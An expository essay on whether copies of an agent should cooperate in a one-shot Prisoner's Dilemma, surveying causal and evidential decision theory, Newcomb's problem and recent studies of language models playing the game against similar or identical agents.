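Here w(π) is the total probability of all universes with that policy, and w(ν) is the total for that environment. S is zero if policy and environment are independent, and positive if they occur together more often than they would by chance. The average of S over all universes is the mutual information between policy and environment, or how much we would learn about one by discovering the other.

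Suppose the technician installs the same program on both machines, choosing a cooperating or a defecting one with equal odds. The two possible universes each have a probability of 1/2, and so does each policy and each environment. With logarithms to base 2, S is log (1/2 ÷ 1/4) = 1 bit. If she chose the two programs separately, all four combinations would have a probability of 1/4 and S would be zero. At the threshold match rate of 0.75, with both moves equally common, S averages about 0.19 bits.

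Meulemans and colleagues call the agent's beliefs "decoupled" when S is zero in every universe. They prove that an agent with decoupled beliefs behaves just like a conventional agent that does not include itself in its model.

An agent can't decide what to do from the number of shared bits alone, though. If the technician crosses the wires on the second machine so that it always makes the opposite move, the two still share 1 bit, but the link strength is −1. Two copies that cooperate at random with the same probability, equally likely to be 45% or 55%, also share 1 bit, but their moves are almost unrelated, with a link strength of 0.01. Meulemans and colleagues accept that their quantity measures any coupling between policy and environment, even when the two are dissimilar. They use the word "similarity" because that is the kind of coupling they want to study.

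Shared information helps more directly with prediction. The total prediction error of an agent that updates by Bayes' rule has a known upper limit, which is lower the more probability the agent first gave to the true universe. Taking similarity into account lowers this limit by exactly S. The actual error may not fall, since Meulemans and colleagues found cases in which S is very large but agents make identical predictions whether or not they allow for similarity. The agent that allows for similarity predicts at least as well as the other when results are averaged over all universes, weighted by the prior.

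### Learning that the other player is a copy

In one of their examples, two identical agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly, and each cares only about the current round. Neither knows that they are identical. Each starts by assigning probability α to the other following the same policy, and 1 − α to the other's policy being a separate draw from a common pool. The policies are deterministic, so an agent's link strength is its current probability that the other is a copy. It should cooperate when that probability exceeds one half.

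Let m be the chance that a policy from the pool would have defected in every round so far. If both agents have always defected, the probability that they are copies is

α ÷ (α + (1 − α) × m)

The factor m appears because two separate draws would each have to produce a policy that defects throughout, while copies need only one such draw. The result exceeds one half when α is greater than m ÷ (1 + m), the condition Meulemans and colleagues derive.

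Suppose α is 0.3, half the pool defects in the first round, and a quarter defects in both of the first two rounds. Each agent starts out 30% sure that the other is a copy, so it defects. After one matching round, it is 46% sure and defects again. After two, it is 63% sure, and both agents cooperate from then on.

The factor m corrects for the base rate. If nearly every policy in the pool defects, m stays close to 1, and a long run of matching defections is little evidence of copying. If α is low enough, the agents defect forever, even though they are identical.

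### Why a preference for simplicity creates links

Meulemans and colleagues argue that α should be large because universes with copies are simpler. They use a prior based on Ray Solomonoff's work, which gives a universe a weight of about 2^−K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Describing two unrelated agents takes two programs, while describing two copies takes one program and an instruction to run it twice. If each agent's program takes 1,000 bits, the first description takes about 2,000 bits and the second only slightly more than 1,000.

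They prove that this prior couples policies and environments, whatever programming language we use to measure length, and that it contains pairs that share as much information as we like. To show this, they build a policy and an environment around the same long piece of code. A program for the whole universe has to include that code only once, so it is much shorter than the two separate descriptions put together.

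The theorem doesn't show that α is above one half. A universe with two identical 1,000-bit agents has about 2^1,000 times the weight of a universe with two particular different ones, but there are also about 2^1,000 times as many ways to choose two different agents, so the two factors roughly cancel. The remaining difference depends on how many bits the language needs to encode "run it twice" compared with "now read another program". A preference for simplicity therefore guarantees some link between agents, but the link may be too weak to justify cooperating until the agents have seen more of each other's behaviour.

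### Embedded equilibria

In an embedded equilibrium, each player's policy is its best response, given how the players' policies depend on one another. But if both players are certain to cooperate, their actual behaviour doesn't show what would happen if one of them defected.

Meulemans and colleagues solve this by mixing that behaviour with a small amount of a "dependency distribution", which gives a probability to each universe that the agents' relationship allows. They let that amount shrink towards zero. Universes in which a player defects come only from the dependency distribution, so it alone determines what follows from defecting. All the players know and use this distribution.

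If the dependency distribution contains only matching moves, a player that considers defecting expects 1 instead of 2, and mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. If the other player would cooperate regardless, defecting gets 3, and mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium. Between these extremes, suppose the distribution has a match rate of p for both moves. Cooperating gets 2, because each player is already certain that the other will cooperate, and defecting gets 3 − 2p. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium once p reaches 0.5. This threshold is lower than 0.75 because it applies to players who already expect cooperation and are deciding whether to keep it up. An agent that doesn't yet know what either player will do still needs a match rate above 0.75 to prefer cooperating.

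Meulemans and colleagues also define a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each player responds to its own beliefs about how the policies depend on one another. Those beliefs need only be right about what actually happens. In repeated games, under certain assumptions, their agents come arbitrarily close to this equilibrium. If the agents also share a prior, their behaviour comes close to that of an embedded equilibrium.

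The most demanding assumption is the "grain of truth", which requires the agent's hypotheses to be broad enough to cover the actual universe, including the agent itself. This is hard to satisfy because adding one agent's policy to another's list of hypotheses may change the second agent's best policy. We then have to add the new policy to the first agent's list, which may change the first agent's policy. Meulemans and colleagues avoid this circularity with idealised agents that consult an oracle, a device that no real system has. The oracle can answer questions about programs that themselves use the oracle.

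Even with a grain of truth, an agent may never correct a false belief about an action it doesn't try. A copy convinced that cooperating would be catastrophic will keep defecting, so it will never observe anything that contradicts this belief. Meulemans and colleagues prove that when agents also have to learn what rewards their actions bring, any set of deterministic policies is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some set of beliefs. So even if we know that agents have reached such an equilibrium, we can't tell whether they cooperate unless we also know what they believe about the actions they avoid.

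An agent can also cooperate with its copy without recognising any similarity. In another of their examples, a conventional agent gives some probability to the hypothesis that its environment copies whatever it does. After enough rounds in which the moves match, it accepts this hypothesis and cooperates, because it believes its own move causes the other player's. It predicts as well as an agent that knows it is facing a copy, but its causal model is wrong.

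## Judging whether defecting against a copy is a mistake

A causal and an evidential decision theorist can agree on everything a copy knows before it chooses, including that its twin will make the same move. They will still give it opposite advice, and calculating the link between the copies cannot show who is right.

Bonanno, in *Counterfactuals and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, traces the disagreement to a single belief. He uses a basic definition, under which a choice is rational if it is optimal given the chooser's preferences and beliefs. Suppose a player believes that the other will cooperate if she cooperates and defect if she defects. With the standard payoffs, she expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so cooperating is rational for her. This is a weak standard, since it also counts as rational the people who sold their homes in 2011 because a preacher had told them that God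 would take the elect to heaven that May. Anyone who thinks that cooperating is a mistake has to find something wrong with the player's belief.

Bonanno thinks the belief is at least coherent. His simplest model has two possible states: both players cooperate, or both defect. If a player in the first state supposes that she defects, she has to imagine the second, the only one in which she defects. Critics such as Robert Stalnaker and William Harper point out that the players choose independently, and conclude that supposing a different move of one's own should leave one's beliefs about the other player's move unchanged. That requires adding a state in which she defects and the other player cooperates. Two exact copies that work properly cannot end up in that state, though two strangers easily could. The two sides therefore disagree about whether a copy should base its choice on something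 it knows won't happen.

### The case for defecting

Lewis thought that each prisoner is better off taking the thousand dollars than he would have been leaving it, however alike the two prisoners are, because his partner's choice doesn't depend on his own.

In James Joyce's version of Newcomb's problem, quoted in Greene's *Success-First Decision Theories* (2018), a psychologist stops you on your way to the bank and offers you a thousand dollars. He tells you that last Friday he paid a million into your account if he expected you to refuse, and nothing if he expected you to accept. Refusing the thousand won't add to your balance, because he has already either paid in the million or not.

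In the twins' case, suppose a technician wants this copy to do well and can see the other machine's output before this copy chooses. Whichever move she sees, she will hope this copy defects. The copy can't hear her, but it knows what she would advise, and it seems perverse to reject advice that a better-informed friend would be certain to give.

Once a copy learns its twin's move, EDT agrees with the technician that it should defect, because its own move is no longer evidence of its twin's. Neal discusses a similar argument by the philosopher John Pollock about a version of Newcomb's problem in which a gene explains both the prediction and the choice. Pollock argues that if you would take both boxes whichever variant of the gene you learned you had, you should also take both without knowing which you have. Ahmed replies that these are different problems, because your act is evidence of what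 is in the box only until you learn which variant you have.

Ahmed's reply is stronger for copies than for people with genes. If the technician tells only one copy what the other has done, the copies no longer have the same input, so their moves needn't match. If she tells both "your twin cooperates" and each responds by defecting, what she told them is false. So advice that suits an informed copy may not suit an uninformed one. This weakens the appeal to the technician's advice, but it doesn't affect Lewis's claim that nothing one copy does will alter the other's output.

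Cooperators don't have to deny that claim. They can say that a copy gets 2 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, and that this is all it needs to know. *Two-boxing is irrational* explains how Allan Gibbard and William Harper would answer, using the corresponding pair of statements about Newcomb's problem. They read "if I were to one-box" without backtracking, which means they hold the prediction fixed. On that reading, the statement about the act the agent doesn't perform is always false. If a copy is going to defect, it does get 1 by defecting, but it would get 0 by cooperating, not 2. Cooperators who accept both statements are rejecting this reading.

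### The case for cooperating

Two copies that work properly will finish the game with 2 each or 1 each. A copy that defects in the hope of getting 3, or for fear of getting 0, is acting on an outcome that it knows won't happen. If a copy is 99% sure its twin will defect, CDT gives cooperating a score of 0.02 and defecting 1.02. But a copy that learned it had cooperated should expect a payoff of 2, so supporters of cooperation object that 0.02 is the wrong score.

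A causal decision theorist can answer that the scores compare the effects of the two actions and aren't forecasts. Those effects differ by the 1 that defecting saves. The causal decision theorist rejects the premise that an agent should rank its actions by what it would expect on learning that it had taken them.

The impossibility of mismatched moves also proves less than it seems to. If all smokers and no abstainers had a lesion that always causes cancer, nobody would smoke without getting cancer. But someone who thought she should smoke when the correlation was weaker would have no obvious reason to change her mind. The copies' program also has only one output on this input. If that output is "defect", mutual cooperation is impossible too, and a copy considers it only because it hasn't finished its calculation. Defenders of cooperation therefore need a reason to hold fixed the match between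 the moves rather than the other copy's move.

One reason given for calling defection a mistake is that a copy controls its twin's move. Suppose that each machine has a screen on which the program can display any message. Whatever one copy displays, its twin displays too, even if the copy picks the message on a whim or changes its mind at the last moment. It couldn't make the screens differ even if someone offered it a fortune. According to this argument, the copy can, for practical purposes, put any words it likes on the other screen by putting them on its own. It can likewise make its twin cooperate by cooperating itself.

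This argument relies on compatibilism, the view that an agent can choose freely even if earlier events determine its choice. It doesn't require a signal between the machines or any change to the past. The program and its input already determine what both machines will do. If the copy is still free to choose, its choice settles what the program was always going to output. Supporters say a deterministic agent has no more control than this over its own future, which earlier events also determine.

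Levinstein and Soares argue that an agent controls her own algorithm, since she is free to cooperate or defect. They conclude that she also controls her twin's algorithm, because it is the same one.

It isn't clear that an agent who controls one run of an algorithm also controls another. A separate deliberation causes what happens on each machine, so a causal decision theorist can accept that the algorithm is the same and still deny that controlling one run means controlling both. The control would also be oddly mutual. If this copy controls its twin, the twin controls this copy just as much, whereas a driver controls a car without being controlled by it. Compatibilism explains how a choice can be free although its causes determine it, but it doesn't remove this difficulty, because a causal decision theorist can be a compatibilist and still count only the effects of the choice as under the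 agent's control.

Supporters of cooperating might appeal to experience. If the copies play a thousand practice rounds for tokens, each copy gets 2 whenever it cooperates and 1 whenever it defects, even when it tries to break the pattern. When they play for real, it will surely expect the same. A defender of defecting can reply that in every round in which a copy got 2, it would have got 3 by defecting. The practice rounds can't refute this, because the moves matched in all of them. The technician has other evidence: when a coin toss set one machine's output, the other machine's output didn't follow. Both sets of results are accurate, and the dispute is about which procedure is more like making a choice.

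The practice rounds are also persuasive only for exact copies. Two agents who merely resemble each other might make the same choice whenever the stakes were high, but different choices once they began to experiment. They could still have an evidential reason to cooperate when the stakes were high, but neither could make whatever it liked appear on the other's screen.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers often ask why, if two-boxing is the smarter choice, one-boxers end up with more money. A cooperator who gets 2 could ask the same of a defector who gets 1.

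Lewis replied on behalf of two-boxers that "we never were given any choice about whether to have a million". He agreed with Gibbard and Harper that if a good predictor rewards people she expects to be irrational, irrational people will be rich. *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* describes this as the dominant view in decision theory, and its two-boxer complains that the predictor only rewards people with irrational dispositions.

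Greene objects that the predictor does not reward irrationality. The predictor fills the box when she predicts one-boxing, and whether one-boxing is irrational is the point in dispute. Greene thinks two-boxers should accept that rational agents end up poorer, without blaming the predictor. The complaint applies even less to the twins, since nobody is handing out rewards. A copy gets 2 because its twin, reasoning in the same way, gave up 1.

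A better reply is that the comparison is unfair. Schwarz imagines a dinner at which supporters of CDT choose from a five-star menu, while supporters of EDT choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The CDT supporters eat better, but this is no evidence for their theory. Schwarz thinks success is relevant only when the agents face the same choice. By this standard, the comparison between copies is unfair too, because a cooperating copy had a choice between 2 and 3, while a defecting copy chose the better of 0 and 1. Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* makes a related point through a fictional two-boxer, who concludes that the sign of rationality is creating wealth in the long run, not having it. Given its twin's move, a copy gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating.

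But Schwarz's host chooses each guest's menu based on the theory the guest has already endorsed. A copy's menu depends on its twin's move, which the twin reaches by the same reasoning the copy is now doing. Someone who treats the twin's move as part of the copy's circumstances will say that cooperators and defectors faced different choices, while someone who treats it as a result of the copy's reasoning will say that they faced the same choice and the cooperators chose better. The appeal to fairness therefore persuades only people who already hold the twin's move fixed.

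Lewis thought the argument from riches ended in a standoff. He concluded that one-boxers need not even admit that a predictor *could* make rational people predictably poor. Suppose a predictor announces that she will leave a million only for people she expects to make the choice EDT calls irrational. If that choice were one-boxing, one-boxers could expect the million, so EDT would recommend one-boxing. If it were two-boxing, EDT would recommend two-boxing for the same reason. No predictor could carry out this policy. One-boxers can therefore consistently believe that an agent about to choose never has reason to expect the irrational choice to be the lucrative one, and two-boxers can just as consistently deny it. *Richness and rationality* also defends the view that the argument from riches doesn't settle whether CDT is adequate.

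The argument also causes trouble for EDT. Greene points out that when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, evidential and causal decision theorists both tend to end up poor, so someone with a third theory could put the same question to both of them. Neal describes a case in which EDT recommends one-boxing even though two-boxers are always richer. The predictor fills everyone's opaque box if most people in the population would take one box, and otherwise fills nobody's. The participants know that the share of one-boxers is either 80% or 20%, but not which. A participant who considers herself typical and takes one box should be 80% confident that most people would do the same, so EDT recommends one-boxing. But either everyone gets the million or nobody does, so two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers.

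Neal thinks an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma is more like this case than like Newcomb's problem, because the other player's move isn't a prediction about anyone in particular. In his example, two embezzlers, Alice and Sue, come from the same population. Each has arranged for the other to receive $1 million, and each can cancel that payment and send herself $1,000 instead. Alice doesn't know how many people of her kind would cooperate, so cooperating would make her somewhat more confident that Sue will too. At these stakes, EDT recommends cooperating unless Alice already knows as much as if she had watched about 1,000 such people, half of whom cooperated. Neal says she should defect. If we pair people from this population at random, the defectors will be $1,000 better off on average.

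With the standard payoffs, EDT and CDT differ little on what Alice should do. If her knowledge is equivalent to having watched n people, half of whom cooperated, the link strength is 1/(n + 1). Cooperating is better under EDT only if the link strength is more than one half, which requires n < 1. Under both theories, she should defect once she knows even a little about people like herself.

They still disagree about copies. Copies that cooperate get higher average payoffs than copies that defect, because the technician doesn't pair her programs at random. For people who play within their own group, Neal answers that nobody controls which group she belongs to, but supporters of cooperation deny this for exact copies. Neal also sets artificial participants aside as a different problem, and says the correct decision for an AI may not be correct for a human. His defence of defecting is persuasive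 for Alice and Sue, but it needs further argument to cover two runs of one program.

### Testing acts or testing theories

Greene thinks the dispute over Newcomb's problem is really about what to test. Just as a pharmacist compares treatments by their effects on a disease, a decision theorist can use thought experiments to compare either acts or the decision theories that agents use. If we vary the act and hold fixed everything that it doesn't cause, two-boxing makes people $1,000 richer. If we vary the theory, early enough for the predictor to notice, people whose theory recommends one-boxing end up with $1,000,000 and the rest with $1,000. Both experiments measure causal effects. In the smoking lesion problem, smoking comes out ahead in both, because neither the act nor the theory affects who has the lesion.

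Greene tests theories by how well the agents who follow them do, because it would be odd if rationality were a handicap. If agents have the same goals, abilities, beliefs and luck, those who do best should be the most rational. For the test to be fair, the agents should have accurate beliefs and unlimited time to calculate, and the payoffs must not depend directly on which theory an agent holds. If a demon killed everyone who followed CDT, for example, that would not be evidence against CDT. The twins' game meets the last condition, because the payoffs depend only on the moves.

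However, the technician can vary the twins' theory on one machine or on both. Defecting does better when the theory varies on one machine, as with changing a register, and cooperating does better when it varies on both, as with changing the master disk. Greene says the experiment should begin when the agent can first adopt a theory, and should count only what follows from adopting it. When an agent's theory can't affect the result, for example because the predictor made her prediction before the agent was born, Greene says we would be testing whatever produced the agent, not the agent's rationality.

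The master disk produced both copies. By Greene's rule, changing the theory on the disk tests the disk, and testing a copy requires changing its own machine. Applied strictly, the causal version of Greene's approach therefore seems to favour defecting, unless the program adopted its theory before the technician copied it. The requirement of equal luck doesn't settle the question either, because a defender of defecting will regard a cooperative twin as luck, while a defender of cooperating will regard it as the result of reasoning well.

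### Paying to become cooperative

Suppose the program is still on a single machine and knows the technician is about to copy it. It follows CDT and wants each copy to do well. If it stays as it is, both copies will defect and get 1. If it has its code altered so that it cooperates, the alteration will be an ordinary physical cause of both copies' moves, and each will get 2. CDT therefore recommends giving up any amount below 1 per copy to have the alteration made.

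After the copying, CDT recommends the reverse. A copy that cares only about its own payoff would give up any amount of payoff less than 1 to have the alteration removed from its own machine, whatever the other copy does. The recommendation changes even if the copy has learned nothing new about the game or its twin, because one alteration could affect both machines before the copying but only one afterward.

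This shows that a CDT agent that expects to be copied has a reason to stop following CDT in games against its copies. It doesn't show that copies of an *unaltered* program should cooperate, or even that the altered copies are acting rationally. If an eccentric paid a million dollars to anyone who came to believe that whales are fish, the belief might be worth acquiring, but it would still be false. The philosopher David Gauthier held that if it is rational to adopt a disposition, it is also rational to act on it later. Parfit (2001) argued against him in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, and defenders of defecting can likewise agree that the disposition to cooperate is worth having while denying that it makes cooperating rational.

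The whale case is an imperfect analogy. Someone could believe that whales are fish for long enough to collect the money, then return to the truth. But a copy can't go back to defecting and keep its twin's cooperation, because the same reasoning would lead its twin to defect too. A defender of defecting could answer that this only describes what will happen to copies that reconsider, and that each would still have done better by defecting alone.

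Anyone who wants to derive cooperation from an earlier plan must also specify how much earlier. Greene compares three proposals. Gauthier's amounts to the rule that one should carry out a plan now if it was once best to follow it. For the twins, the best plan before the copying is to cooperate and the best plan afterwards is to defect, so the rule gives no answer until we choose a time. Edward McClennen proposes following the plans one actually resolved to follow. If a copy first hears of the game after the copying, it has made no resolution, so it defects.

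Christopher Meacham's proposal doesn't require the agent to have actually made a resolution. The agent follows the strategy it would have chosen from its initial beliefs, before it had any evidence. If it judges strategies by their causal effects, its choice depends on how likely it initially thinks it is that the crucial event is still to come. In Newcomb's problem, that event is the prediction, and Greene calculates that a probability of about 0.1% is enough to favour one-boxing. For the twins, it is the copying. A cooperative strategy gains 1 if the copying hasn't happened yet and loses 1 if it has, so the agent would have to think it more than 50% likely that the copying is still to come. Greene doubts that an agent without any evidence would have such definite probabilities.

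Cooperators don't need the argument from precommitment, since the argument from control works just as well for copies that made no plan. The precommitment argument is more useful to the technician who installs the software. She chooses for both machines at once, so if she wants both copies to score well, CDT recommends installing the cooperating program, even if she believes that each copy would do better for itself by defecting.

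### Could the agent be the simulation?

Neal's argument that CDT recommends one-boxing against a nearly perfect predictor would avoid part of the conflict. The argument relies on the participant not knowing whether she is the real person or the simulation whose choice determines what goes into the opaque box, and Neal supposes that the two are equally likely. The table shows what she gains by taking one box instead of two, depending on whom she cares about.

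| | She wants the real participant to do well, whoever she is | She cares only about herself |
|---|---|---|
| She is the real participant | −$1,000 | −$1,000 |
| She is the simulation | +$1,000,000 | $0 |
| Average | +$499,500 | −$500 |

CDT therefore recommends one-boxing if she wants the real participant to do well. If she cares only about herself, it recommends two-boxing, because the simulation will presumably end soon after her choice, before she could benefit from the money.

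Neal thinks it would be bizarre for a simulation to have no sympathy for a person whose thoughts are nearly identical to its own. He even doubts that such selfishness is coherent, arguing that who a person is changes from minute to minute, so someone who cared only about "me" would have no reason to care about her own future. This argument seems incomplete, because a person can care about her future self on the grounds that it will grow out of her present one, and the real participant doesn't grow out of the simulation. Decision theorists also usually take an agent's goals as given, so a theory that gave the right advice only to agents who sympathize with their simulations would need other advice for agents who don't.

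Not knowing which machine they are on gives the selfish copies in the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma no reason to cooperate under CDT. Suppose instead that each copy is sympathetic, and values each unit of its twin's payoff at w times a unit of its own. By cooperating, a copy loses 1 unit and its twin gains 2, which the copy values at 2w − 1 in total, so CDT recommends cooperating if w is more than one half. But then the game is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma, since cooperating is better whatever the other copy does.

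If Neal is right that selfishness towards a near-duplicate makes no sense, two exact copies may never face a real Prisoner's Dilemma, though he doesn't draw this conclusion. When he discusses the dilemma late in the paper, his players are Alice and Sue. Neither could mistake herself for the other, and he stipulates that neither cares about the other's welfare. He can therefore consistently recommend one-boxing against a simulating predictor and defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But he doesn't address selfish copies, the case that critics of CDT consider the most damaging.

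Those critics add that the case for cooperating doesn't depend on uncertainty about identity. Suppose the technician labels the machines A and B, and the program reads its label but reasons the same way whichever it finds. Each copy now knows which one it is, but their moves still match and CDT still recommends defecting. Anyone who thought a copy should cooperate before it could read its label will surely still think so afterwards. A predictor may not need a simulation either, since she could rely on genes or on the past behaviour of similar people. Neal accepts that she could predict fairly well this way, but he recommends taking both boxes against her, so critics who would take one box still disagree with him about that case.

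Neal also rejects the idea that a participant and her simulations should count as one person who must make a single choice. He imagines a predictor who runs three simulations and predicts whatever the majority choose. If every version takes one box with a probability of about 99.98%, the real participant's expected payoff is $1,000,000.08, eight cents more than if they all always took one box. She gains because her random draw can differ from theirs, so she occasionally takes both boxes after the simulations have secured the million. Twins who cooperate with the same probability as each other get no such gain, because their expected payoff rises with that probability and is highest when they always cooperate.

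Neal leaves open whether running an AI and its duplicate on digital computers, in identical artificial surroundings, would produce two conscious beings or only one. If there were only one, it would receive both machines' payoffs. It would lose 1 and gain 2 by cooperating on either machine, so even a selfish agent that followed CDT would cooperate.

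## Examining what AI copies do and what training teaches them

Two runs of the same language model are the closest existing match to the twins in the thought experiment. A language model writes text one word at a time, and its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, determine how likely each next word is. Two agents that use the same model and receive the same prompt are therefore equally likely to cooperate. They can still make different moves, because each run usually picks its words at random according to those likelihoods. When the runs pick separately, their choices are less strongly linked than those of copies that always match.

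Researchers have had such models play Prisoner's Dilemmas and have also asked them which decision theory is right. The models' moves and stated views are separate evidence, because a model that endorses cooperating with a copy might still defect when it plays, or the reverse.

### One-shot games with no mention of similarity

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) tested six models on four one-shot games in which cooperating lowers the player's own payoff but raises the group's total. One was a Prisoner's Dilemma with the standard payoffs. Each model had instructions to maximise its own points. The newer models defected almost every time, and only GPT-4o, a 2024 model, cooperated about half the time.

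Earlier studies had attributed defection to training models to reason at length before they answer. In these games, newer models that didn't reason at length defected too. Only a few of the written explanations, all from one model, mentioned trust or the welfare of the group.

Tewolde and colleagues then simulated a population in which models with higher payoffs became more common. GPT-4o died out, and the other models earned less once they could no longer exploit it. The average payoff fell from 0.07 to 0.02, on a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

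These results give a baseline. If a newer model cooperates after reading that the other player resembles it, a general habit of cooperating probably isn't the reason.

### Telling a model how similar the other player is

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the same game with a similarity score from 0% to 100%, in steps of ten. They told each model that the other agent's decision-making was that percentage similar to its own, meaning how similarly the two reason and reach conclusions about the same strategic problem. They also told it that each agent was independently trying to maximise its own points and that both could see the score.

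| Model | Cooperation as the score rises from 0% to 100% |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | Changes sharply from never to always |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | Changes from never to always over several steps |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | Changes from never to always |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Never cooperates |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Rises to 70% at a score of 80%, then falls back to zero |
| GPT-4o | Randomises at every score, cooperating slightly more as it rises |

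The six models in the first three rows reached full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. Gemini, Grok and Qwen also cooperated to some extent when told only that a score existed but was unavailable.

Kundu and colleagues collected ten responses from each model at each score. A model that defects one time in ten would still show no defections in ten responses about 35% of the time, so "always" and "never" are approximate. They also chose models that were affordable to run, so the list includes small ones such as GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The results may not hold for the strongest models from the same companies.

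The wording of the prompt took several attempts. An early version used only the sentence "you are X% similar to your opponent", which the models read in at least three ways: as a resemblance in style or values, as a correlation between the two answers, or as the chance that both answers came from the same distribution. Each reading requires a different calculation. Topper's phrase "80% correlated" has the same ambiguity.

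The final wording still allowed more than one calculation. In one response at a score of 40%, Qwen assumed a 40% chance that the other player would copy its move and a 60% chance that the other player would defect regardless. It calculated 0.8 for cooperating and 1.0 for defecting, and correctly concluded that cooperating would be better only above 50%. In a response at 80%, Claude Haiku calculated 1.6 for cooperating and 1.4 for defecting. These figures fit an 80% chance that both players make the same move, and under that reading cooperating is better only above 75%. At a score of 60%, cooperating is therefore better under the first calculation and defecting is better under the second.

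Responses that defected at a score of 100% also relied on the similarity. Claude Haiku and GPT-5.4 mini both reasoned that defecting is better whatever the other player does, that the other player would see this too, and that both would therefore defect. They used the similarity to predict the other player's move, but did not consider what the other player would do if their own conclusion were different. A causal decision theorist would say this is the right way to use the similarity.

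### Do the written reasons explain the moves?

Kundu and colleagues had another model sort the written reasoning into 17 kinds of justification. Maximising one's own payoff was important at every score. Appeals to superrationality became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96% of responses. Concern for total welfare was mostly absent. The models seemed to cooperate because they calculated that cooperating would increase their own payoffs.

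A model's written reasoning may not produce its move, though. When Kundu and colleagues told Gemini to give only a decision, it responded to the similarity scores much as it did when it reasoned first. The change from defecting to cooperating became sharper with more reasoning, so reasoning at length seems to have made Gemini more consistent in a response it already had.

The way the moves changed with the payoffs also suggests calculation. Multiplying every payoff by 3 or 10 made no qualitative difference. But when Kundu and colleagues raised only the benefit of the other player's cooperation, from 2 to 5 and then to 10, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma came close to full cooperation at scores of only 10% to 30%. With a larger benefit, a weaker link is enough to justify giving up 1 to cooperate.

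But rewording the prompt to say how *different* the players were, with the percentages reversed, also changed the moves. Gemma then cooperated only when the difference was 0%, and Claude Haiku stopped cooperating altogether. A player who is 20% different is presumably 80% similar, so a model that had inferred the link from the score would make the same move in both versions.

*More at Stake* (2026) reports similar instability in repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas, where cooperation depended on the language of the prompt and the size of the payoffs. When no payoff was larger than 1, all five models cooperated more if the prompt gave them a selfish persona than if it gave them a cooperative one. At larger payoffs, Claude and Gemini cooperated more with the cooperative persona. An evaluator who tests only one wording and one payoff table may therefore be measuring something narrower than a model's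 attitude to its copies.

### An equilibrium for similar players

Kundu and colleagues define a "similarity equilibrium" to describe the models' behaviour. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy while everyone else's strategy stays the same. In a similarity equilibrium, a player considering a change assumes that the other player will make the same change with probability b and otherwise keep the original strategy. All players start with the same strategy, which is an equilibrium if no change would raise a player's expected payoff under this assumption.

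With the standard payoffs, we can find the threshold by starting from each of the two matching outcomes:

- If both players defect, each gets 1. A player who considers cooperating expects the other to switch too with probability b, which pays 2, and otherwise gets 0. The switch is worth 2b, so it pays if b is above 1/2.
- If both players cooperate, each gets 2. A player who considers defecting expects 3 − 2b, as in an embedded equilibrium with a match rate of b, so defecting pays only if b is below 1/2.

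Mutual cooperation is therefore the only similarity equilibrium when b is above one half, and mutual defection is the only one when b is below it. When b is exactly one half, any shared probability of cooperating is an equilibrium. A similarity equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium when b is 0, and it is whichever shared strategy is best for everyone when b is 1.

The threshold is 1/2 rather than 3/4 because b is the link strength, not a match rate. Starting from mutual defection, if one player switches to cooperation, the other cooperates with probability b. If the first player doesn't switch, the other never cooperates. Qwen's calculation at 40% has the same form. Gemini fits the model best when it reasons at length, because its switching point is then close to 50%.

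A similarity equilibrium doesn't always exist. Kundu and colleagues construct a three-action game that has none for any b strictly between 0 and 1. They offer the concept as a description of how models behave, and don't claim that it determines what an ideally rational agent should do.

### Scores that carry no information

In the main experiment, the scores did not come from any measurement. Kundu and colleagues then told the models that each score came from comparing the two agents on a particular test, such as a personality questionnaire, a set of moral dilemmas or an exam of very hard academic questions. Two of the "tests" were controls in which an outside process generated a series of die rolls or coin tosses for each agent, so any agreement between the two agents was due to chance.

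An agent should ignore a score based on dice because it is no evidence about how the other player reasons, so even an evidential decision theorist would defect. Gemini and Claude Haiku cooperated when the random tests gave high scores. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly ignored these scores, but when the score was 100%, DeepSeek cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%. The models also responded in much the same way to scores from relevant and irrelevant tests, although the prompt encouraged them to consider the difference.

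This weakens the case that the earlier results show sound evidential reasoning. A model that cooperates at a score of 90% may have inferred what the score implies about the other player, or it may just associate the word "similar" with cooperating. The main experiment can't distinguish these explanations, but the random scores suggest that the second at least partly explains the behavior of several models.

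Kundu and colleagues also calculated real similarity scores for pairs of models, based on how often the two gave the same answer to 150 questions on each of several tests. When the models played with these scores, average payoffs were about 1.73 and 1.71 for the moral and personality tests, but only 1.02 for the academic exam, because the models so often gave different answers on it. When the models instead judged their similarity after reading each other's exam answers and explanations, they gave much higher scores, and the average payoff rose to 1.62.

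Agreement on a test measures how often models give the same answer, so it can be high without any link between them, for example when nearly every model gives the accepted answer to a moral question. Agreement on personality or ethics questions also may not carry over to Prisoner's Dilemmas. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score in the main experiment, so a model that cooperates with it because they gave similar answers to a questionnaire can expect to get 0.

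In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Za, Panos and Čuhel examined whether models cooperate with copies because they are copies. They analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven models and found that, once they controlled for how strongly the other agent's choices correlated with the model's own, models cooperated as much with strangers as with copies. EDT and FDT would lead us to expect this result, which is evidence against a simple loyalty to one's own kind. They also found that the same instruction to be "rational" had opposite effects on different families of models, which is unsurprising given that decision theorists disagree about what rationality requires in these cases.

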